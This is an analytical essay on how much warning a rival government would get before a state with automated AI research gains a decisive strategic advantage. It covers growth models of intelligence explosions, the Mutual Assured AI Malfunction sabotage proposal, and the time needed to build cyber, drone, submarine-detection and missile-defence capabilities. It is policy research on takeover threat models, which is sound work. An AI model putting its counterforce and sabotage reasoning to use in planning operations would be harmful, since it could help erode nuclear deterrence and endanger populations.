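# Warning Time and Time to Decisive Advantage in a Fast AI Takeoff

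## The interval in question and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies already use their own systems for part of the engineering of the next ones, and those systems may one day do most of it. If that happened in one country first, AI there could improve much faster than elsewhere, and the country could turn its lead into military and economic power that others could not resist. A rival government that learned of the change would want to know how long it had before the other country became too strong to stop, and whether that was long enough to decide on a response, carry it out and see it take effect.

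*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Nobody has observed such a transition, and estimates of its length run from minutes to centuries, but we can still say in advance which durations matter and how they combine.

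### Automated research, takeoff and decisive advantage

*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing and building better AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses a stricter term, "intelligence recursion", for fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that years of progress happen within months. In the paper's example, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year. Automated research need not produce an explosion, since the gains could level off quickly. The paper adds that even a non-explosive recursion might put one state ahead of its rivals.

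*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration to ask what people could do in each case. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff leaves time to adapt, but in a fast one, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

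Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Katja Grace (2014), in her reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, found his case for the faster speeds weak, and the underlying dispute over growth models is still open. For a rival government, the moderate range matters most. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if the takeoff is too fast, the rival may be blindsided, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage; a takeoff of months to years probably leaves time to notice and respond. A six-month takeoff counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it is fast for a government that has to agree on a military operation.

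A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. Bostrom defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted by a reader in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). A nuclear-armed state would find it very hard to gain such an advantage over another. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) likewise holds that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require superintelligent AI to undermine that power's ability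 to credibly threaten retaliation.

### The accounting

A government cares about the time between the start of automated research and the loss of its own power to resist. Takeoff speed alone does not determine this interval, because takeoff is measured between two levels of AI ability. The government's interval can be longer than takeoff, since new weapons may take time to build after the AI that designed them exists. It can also be shorter, since a lead short of superintelligence might already be enough to overcome the government's resistance.

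*Time to decisive advantage* therefore runs from the start of automated AI research to a decisive strategic advantage. *Detection lag* runs from the same start to the moment when a rival government has a justified belief that automated research is under way. *Response time* is what the government needs to decide, carry out its decision and see it take effect. The remaining two quantities follow by subtraction:

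warning time = time to decisive advantage − detection lag

slack = warning time − response time

In a hypothetical case, one state automates its AI research and would reach a decisive advantage after 12 months. Its rival finds out after 5 months and needs 4 months to respond, so it has 7 months of warning and 3 months of slack. If the advantage came after 8 months instead, with everything else unchanged, the rival would have 3 months of warning and minus 1 month of slack, so a response begun on the day of detection would take effect a month too late.

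| Months (invented figures) | Slower advantage | Faster advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decisive advantage | 12 | 8 |
| Detection lag | 5 | 5 |
| Warning time | 7 | 3 |
| Response time | 4 | 4 |
| Slack | 3 | −1 |

Detecting a takeoff a month sooner gains as much time as responding a month faster. Governments have reason to doubt that they can do either quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect an intelligence explosion to require decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

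Positive slack means only that a response can take effect in time. Whether the response works depends on which forms of sabotage are available and how much delay each would cause. Negative slack rules out a response that starts from nothing at detection, but a government that had decided and prepared beforehand would have a shorter response time and might still act in time.

The subtraction also wrongly treats the durations as independent. In the discussion under Grace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Bostrom that a sudden jump in AI capability could be decisive, especially if few people elsewhere had seen it coming. If progress were more gradual, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. On that view, a long detection lag both uses up warning time and lets the leader gain a decisive advantage sooner, because rivals who don't know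 about the leader's progress won't try to match it. A leader who fears sabotage also has a reason to conceal its progress.

### Where the clock starts and stops

No agreed event marks the beginning of automated AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, asked about red lines, thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. Participants disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters thought they would be hard to define. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk" that motivated it. AI systems can cross a measurable threshold, such as a benchmark score or the share of code written by AI, without an explosion following, and an explosion might begin before they reach it.

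Bostrom's candidate is the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own actions mainly drive its further improvement. Grace used Google as an illustration. If the company makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. This kind of feedback exists long before crossover and grows gradually. Delaney likewise calls recursive self-improvement a fuzzy and continuous line, which a state could approach in steps too small to provoke anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of recursive self-improvement are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

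Vagueness about the starting point does not affect warning time, because moving that point changes time to decisive advantage and detection lag by the same amount. If the clock in the invented case starts two months later, the time to advantage falls from 12 months to 10 and the detection lag from 5 to 3, so the warning time is still 7 months. The calculation goes wrong when the two figures have different starting points. An analyst who takes the time to advantage from a growth model that starts at full automation, and the detection lag from a study that starts at partial automation, will not get a valid warning time by subtracting one from the other.

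Disagreement about the end point is also disagreement about the slack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that many advocates of racing seem to picture a threshold, a capability level N at which an AI's owner gains decisive power over everyone else, including those at level N−1. They find this far from obvious. Decisive power may instead depend on being far enough ahead, and a competitor able to steal the leader's model weights, the files that hold what a trained system has learned, may never fall that far behind. Delaney also thinks the advantage depends on the size of the lead, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy.

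If decisive advantage means crossing a capability threshold, the time to reach it has a definite length, at least in principle. If it means a gap over a rival, the length depends on how fast the rival is moving, and the interval never ends if the rival stays close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would take. It also raises the question of whether propaganda and persuasion could deliver one without a physical attack.

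People can disagree about whether a country held a decisive advantage even in hindsight. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader suggested that the United States may have had one just after building the atomic bomb, if it had been willing to attack Soviet cities immediately. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. These are informal comments and don't settle the question. But a government trying to predict the month in which a rival will gain a decisive advantage has a harder task, because it must judge without hindsight.

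### Estimates and true values

A government can only estimate its slack, and when it detects automated research it may not know how long the research has been running. Suppose the government in the invented case believes that anywhere from 3 to 11 months remain, with every value in that range equally likely. Its central estimate is 7 months, which leaves 3 months of slack after a 4-month response. But there is also a one-in-eight chance that fewer than 4 months remain and it is already too late. From the same assessment, one minister could conclude that there is time to negotiate and another that the operation should begin immediately.

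AI makes such estimates unusually poor. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties will probably reach different views of the balance of power. Good intelligence would only partly help because, as Delaney notes, a state might track its rival's technical progress accurately and still fail to predict what that progress will lead to. A government that overestimates how much time it has waits too long, while one that underestimates it may attack when there was time to talk.

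### Preventive and pre-emptive action

A *preventive strike* is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, such as bombing a factory that will build enemy aircraft in three years. A state makes a *pre-emptive strike* when it believes that the other side is about to attack, for example by bombing an airfield where enemy crews are loading aircraft for a raid.

Writers on AI often blur the distinction between preventive and preemptive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "preventive sabotage" and elsewhere of preemptive attacks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* describes states that would preemptively sabotage projects they perceived as imminent threats to their survival. On the usual definitions, nearly every attack on a rival's AI research would be preventive, since the rival has not ordered an assault and is at most close to being able to make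 one with impunity. The difference affects timing, because a state acting preemptively can judge its deadline from the rival's visible preparations, while a state acting preventively has to infer one from an estimate of future power.

That inference can produce *use-it-or-lose-it pressure*, the incentive to act now because the ability to act will soon be gone. Some further terms come from the ways nuclear-armed states have long coped with deadlines of minutes. *Launch on warning* means launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. *Pre-delegation* gives subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions. An *automatic trigger* is a rule that a stated event sets off a response without a fresh political decision; Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. All of these save response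 time but add no warning time.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The interval became a policy question in 2025 through a proposal called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, replied that rivals would sabotage any bid for unilateral AI dominance rather than wait for it to succeed. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, they argued, and the expectation of it would deter the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues presented this both as a description of the current position of the AI superpowers and as an arrangement worth stabilising. Delaney breaks the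 descriptive claim into three steps: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence; China therefore attacks American AI development; and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first step a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% if the steps before it hold, for a combined probability of roughly 25%. These figures are his own judgements and are not based on measurements.

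Every step of MAIM depends on timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the key assumptions behind threats of force against AI projects: that outsiders can monitor progress up to some level, and that interrupting it there would forestall smarter-than-human systems. Monitoring has to detect that progress quickly, and the interruption has to take effect before the project gains a decisive advantage. A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it expects to have enough time to act, and it deters only if the target state believes so too.

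## How fast automated AI research could raise AI capability

The 12 months and 8 months in the invented cases were placeholders. A better figure for the time to decisive advantage must start from how quickly AI would improve once AI systems did the research. Most estimates of that speed come from growth models borrowed from economics. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that the improvement could be very fast. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

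The paper's argument depends on a feedback loop. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, according to GovAI's summary of the paper. Those systems would help build better ones, which would increase the effective workforce again. Diminishing returns counteract this, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

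### The feedback equation

Most of the models start from a theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into new technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how modellers apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing hardware can supply, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

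rate of improvement in A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, twice the labour gives twice the output, and at lower values some of the extra effort goes into duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is larger, the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain as software improves.

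Full automation replaces human labour with AI labour, which equals the amount of compute C (processing power) multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C · A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the first equation, holding compute fixed and gathering all the constants into c gives

rate of improvement in A = c · A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

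The percentage growth rate is this divided by A, or c · A^ε. If ε is zero, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and software improves exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If ε is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, so the curve is a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a definite date. Some papers instead use the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is above 0.

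Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress. A hyperbola may still describe much of the rise in capability before some limit slows it, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives Chan and colleagues' central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes ε 0.39. In the original theory, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the labour multiplies output by about 2.6. That could be reasonable if better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. But with these numbers, the explosion depends entirely on increasing returns to research labour, because if λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, ε would be −0.01 and progress would slow very gradually.

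### An illustration in months

The same equation yields the time needed to reach any given multiple of today's software efficiency. Each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by the current rate of improvement. Adding up those times, from the starting level to M times that level, gives

t(M) = (1 − M^(−ε)) / (ε · g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Li and colleagues set g at 0.154 a month, which corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months if growth stayed constant. The table compares the feedback equation at ε = 0.39 with constant exponential growth from the same starting rate.

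| Software efficiency, as a multiple of the start | Months with feedback | Months at constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 44.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.6 | 89.7 |

Li and colleagues warn that these figures illustrate an equation and are not forecasts. The two columns barely differ at the first doubling, but going from a tenfold to a thousandfold improvement takes about 5.7 months with feedback and about 30 months without it. A government that waited for a tenfold improvement before taking the matter seriously would have used up most of the calendar time with nearly all of the improvement still to come.

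The equation also shows how a modest lead could become a large one. If a rival followed the same path three months behind, constant growth would keep the leader's software 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. Under the feedback equation, the ratio would be 1.7 after three months, 3.6 after a year and about 14 after 15 months, even though the rival would still be three months behind. GovAI's summary warns of this effect, in which modest leads in capability turn into decisive ones.

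Small changes in the set-up move the dates by months. The curve reaches infinity at 16.65 months if the starting growth rate is 0.154, but at 19 months if the first doubling takes a full 4.5 months. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a press account of Chan and colleagues' paper, reports an estimate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing held it back. The equation puts that speed-up at 15 months with the 0.154 starting rate and at 17 months with the 4.5-month first doubling.

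Chance widens the range further. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, the 90% range for the end date is 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each one doubles efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, with a 14% chance that the end comes within the first year. So even a government that knew λ and β exactly could be wrong about the end date by a year or more if AI advances through a few large breakthroughs. Watching the explosion unfold would not solve this problem, because in their model the uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the time remaining.

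### The time round the loop

In the feedback equation, each improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a better system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and he argues that modellers have neglected it.

Ord reasons that if every circuit takes at least some minimum time, say a week, then only a limited number can be completed before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains. Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if the time per circuit shrinks towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many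 doublings are complete after four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink like this. Replacing the most advanced chip-making machinery takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, in seconds. But such quick changes affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

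Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential curve but remain finite on every date. Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Growth starts at the pace human researchers can manage, then accelerates as automation shortens the feedback loop. It settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as the software approaches some limit.

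A rival state could lose its power to resist long before any infinite point, so what matters to it is how much the delay slows the climb to a dangerous level. Li and colleagues prove that in their version of the model any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinite point. They work through a delay of three months, and according to Exame's account of Chan and colleagues, training a large model takes three months or more. Solving the delayed equation numerically with the constants used above gives about 16 months between tenfold and thousandfold efficiency, compared with 5.7 without the delay. That is still roughly twice as fast as constant growth. On these assumptions, the length of a training run affects a rival's warning time more than whether the curve has an infinite point.

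These models also don't directly measure what a government cares about. In most of them, A measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the supply of AI labour. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. He also points out that even unlimited computing efficiency might leave AI weak at tasks where there is no clean way to grade its answers. A thousandfold gain in efficiency therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in weapons or strategy, and turning better AI into military power would take additional time.

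### Probabilities for the first year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden attempted a fuller estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their estimate begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They hold compute constant and assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review, or to understand what is happening.

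Three uncertain quantities then determine the result. The first is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden assume a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The second is r, the returns to research after that initial speed-up, which they assume is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which they assume is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. As software nears the limit, the model lowers r until progress stops. They drew values from these ranges many times and counted the outcomes.

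| AI progress at the recent pace | Achieved within 1 year | Achieved within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought estimates that three years of progress at the recent pace separate GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, from the first ChatGPT. The same amount of progress here would start from AI that already matches human experts in AI research.

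The one-year probabilities depend mostly on the assumed initial jump in the pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to extra compute, so with compute fixed, software must improve at six times its recent pace to produce three years of total progress in one year, and at twenty times to produce ten. Their assumed range for the jump, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, alone implies a 60% chance of at least six and a 17% chance of at least twenty. The simulation's results before rounding are 57% and 18%. Acceleration after the jump matters far more for the four-month figures. Three years of progress in four months would need eighteen times the recent pace, and the initial jump alone gives only about a 20% chance of that, half of what the simulation found. The shortest warning times therefore depend on whether progress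 keeps accelerating after the jump, which is the hardest part of the model to measure.

The evidence for the jump is also weak. One input is a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. Another is a set of interviews in which researchers guessed that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. The model assumes constant compute, which probably makes its estimate too low, but it also assumes that people never slow the work, which makes the estimate too high.

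### Compute as a bottleneck

The most serious dispute over these parameters is about how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which require chips. A company with 900 times as much research labour but no more chips would have plenty of ideas but would have to wait a long time to test them.

Forethought's model assumes that adding labour always raises output, though by less and less. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explains that if labour and compute are instead complements, like cooks and ovens, adding labour to a fixed stock of compute can raise output only up to a hard ceiling. In the essay's example, labour and compute carry equal weight and are mild complements, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the starting output. A 900-fold increase in labour would then raise output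 about tenfold, compared with thirtyfold if labour and compute could substitute for each other as easily as Forethought assumes.

Economists have little data to settle whether limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two alternative models to records of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave compute about two-thirds of the weight in research output, according to an automatically generated summary of their article. Giving labour the remaining third cuts its estimated returns about threefold, to below 1, where each doubling takes longer than the last. The illustration in months leaves out compute constraints. A threefold cut would lower its r from 1.39 to 0.46, and there would be no explosion.

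Even with returns below 1, progress could still be fast for a year, since a large initial jump can produce a lot of progress before it fades. Ho and Whitfill propose replacing the guesswork with experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) covers only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes feedback from other sectors, where research can reinforce itself and the extra economic output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change that result as long as automation spreads quickly enough. Published models have given both 17 months and six years as the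 time to a singularity, which shows how much the answer depends on what the modeller includes. Six years would give a rival time for several rounds of diplomacy.

### Forecasts and evidence up to late 2026

The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, used another method. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI unaided, and then how much AI assistance would shorten the work. According to Forethought, they estimated that AI that matched the best human programmers would speed up research fivefold, and AI that could replace the best researchers would speed it up 417-fold. Forethought's own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the forecast's median scenario, which puts the forecast towards the aggressive end of the range.

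By 2026 the companies were publishing their own measurements. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI found that by mid-August AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues caution that such counts don't measure effective research labour, the L in the equation. An agent may run all day and produce little. OpenAI also noted that its compute had grown over the same period and that people still steered the work.

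That September, people disagreed about whether all this activity made AI improve faster. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His arguments included diminishing returns, the short length of the research tasks that AI could complete and the lack of visible acceleration in AI progress.

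Evidence against the last of these arguments soon appeared. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation by four of its researchers inside Anthropic. METR concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. He puts the finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

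According to a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. However, the report relies on Anthropic's internal capability index and on data that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

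A twofold acceleration is substantial, but it doesn't show that ε is positive. It could be a single increase in speed, like Davidson and Houlden's initial jump, or the start of a continuing acceleration. To tell which, we would need to know whether the next doubling of capability comes faster still, and at what cost. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Noahpinion summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Even good measurements may not settle the dispute, because people who disagree about the speed of takeoff also disagree about how AI research works, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes.

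Several forecasters nevertheless moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's report. Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion seemed set for 2027 after all, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. These are personal judgements, and Mother Jones reports that the more common estimate, even among people worried about such risks, is a few years rather than a few months.

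According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed from the public version, and McCandlish said that it could have helped competitors speed up their own research. The growth models disagree most about bottlenecks, so a foreign government trying to estimate its own deadline would have to assess them by other means.

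## How long it takes to turn better AI into decisive power

The growth models describe very capable software running in data centres. To overpower a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to turn that software into effective operations or weapons. Engineers have to design, test and mass-produce a new weapon, and the armed forces then have to train people and change plans to field it. AI can shorten the design stage most, and simulations can replace some of the tests, but factories and military exercises are harder to speed up.

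The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He accepts that solving a narrow computing problem, such as designing a drug, can have effects almost immediately. A brilliant plan for drone swarms takes longer to have an effect, because people have to build the factories and settle countless small production questions, and the armed forces then face thousands more decisions before they can use the drones. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports that Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

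### Three feedback loops

AI's own development shows the same difference between software and physical production. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. The software loop, which is the one in the growth models, is delayed mainly by the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model.

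In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. Davidson and colleagues base that figure on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has been doubling. A company could equip its largest training run sooner by giving it a bigger share of the new chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories, and each new factory takes years to build.

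Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production, because software research is entirely virtual, chip research needs physical experiments, and chip production needs advanced robots. But they think the slower feedback loops are more likely to keep accelerating. Setting aside regulation and conflict, they put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

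If the software loop fades early, AI far beyond human ability might arrive only after years of industrial expansion. But a software explosion lasting months could improve technology enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking, so a rival can't assume that today's construction times will hold afterward.

### Cyber operations and new weapons

Cyber operations need the least construction. AI systems could search for vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and test it on copies of the target's software, all inside a data centre. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND warned the US Senate Armed Services Committee of a "splendid first cyber strike" that would completely disable the victim's ability to retaliate in cyberspace.

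Disabling nuclear retaliation would be harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons are not networked, and that the first ones contained no computing equipment. The systems that transmit launch orders are a more plausible target. But an attacker couldn't rehearse on the real systems, and Fearon expects most of the damage to be temporary. The attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack, or overthrow the government, before the victim restored its communications. Malware that wrecked the weapons themselves could have longer-lasting effects. None of these writers estimates how long it would take to get into such systems.

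New weapons take time to manufacture. Goldstein and Salib describe a disarming attack imagined by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which better sensors would find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones would disable them. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think producing 300 to 500 million a year by the end of 2030 would be ambitious but physically possible. Even at that rate, a billion drones would take two to three years to make. The wait could be shorter if tiny drones are easier to make, or if superhuman planning replaced the ordinary human managers that Denain and Rivière assume.

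War can speed up production too. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it mobilised. During its war, Ukraine went from making small piloted drones in artisan workshops to making more than 2 million a year. But the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, despite massive government funding. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and usually two years or more in the West, although American companies have converted existing car plants in 6 to 10 months.

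An AI with good tactics would still need equipment. If it could simulate a battle accurately, it might find the easiest route through prepared defences, but that route would still be "far from free", according to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the problem with Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and navies design their submarines to be quiet. AI could pick out faint signals by combining data from thousands of sensors, but a state would first have to install the sensors.

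Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks satellites could do much of the search for submarines. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes radar satellites that can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface, and laser satellites that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines the satellites found. AI could speed up the design of this equipment and do most of the data analysis, but the state would still have to manufacture and launch the satellites and spread the drones across the oceans.

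Pruet and colleagues use undersea sensing to show how far science could get ahead of military planning. They imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 the science would be at the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deploys, the science would already be 50 years ahead of the level expected when that submarine retires.

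The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say that there is no sound way to project how much AI will accelerate science. For example, better superconductors could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, but researchers have not confirmed any AI-assisted breakthrough in that field. The tenfold figure also describes growth in scientific knowledge, not in working equipment. Slow procurement delays the state hunting for submarines as well as the state that owns them, because the hunter must buy new sensors in large numbers and deploy them before they can find anything. Still, a state that takes decades to replace its submarines could not respond by designing a new class and would need quicker measures, such as decoys that play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

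Missile launchers that move by road could become vulnerable sooner. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, according to Winter-Levy, and better software could search that material without any new sensors. The launchers' owner might not know this had happened, but it would have quick and cheap defences, including netting, decoys and movement at night or under cloud.

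### Missile defence

A state that failed to destroy all its rival's weapons would have to intercept the rest. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If each shot succeeded or failed independently, a 90% chance of stopping all 200 would require ten interceptors per warhead, or 2,000 in total. Decoys would raise the number needed.

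Pimpale envisions about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands more on the ground. He argues that AI could make them affordable by cutting the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. His evidence includes the accounts of two space-launch companies, which spend 31% to 51% of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale gives some reason to think this is possible, since a satellite navigation device can cost over $100,000 while its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

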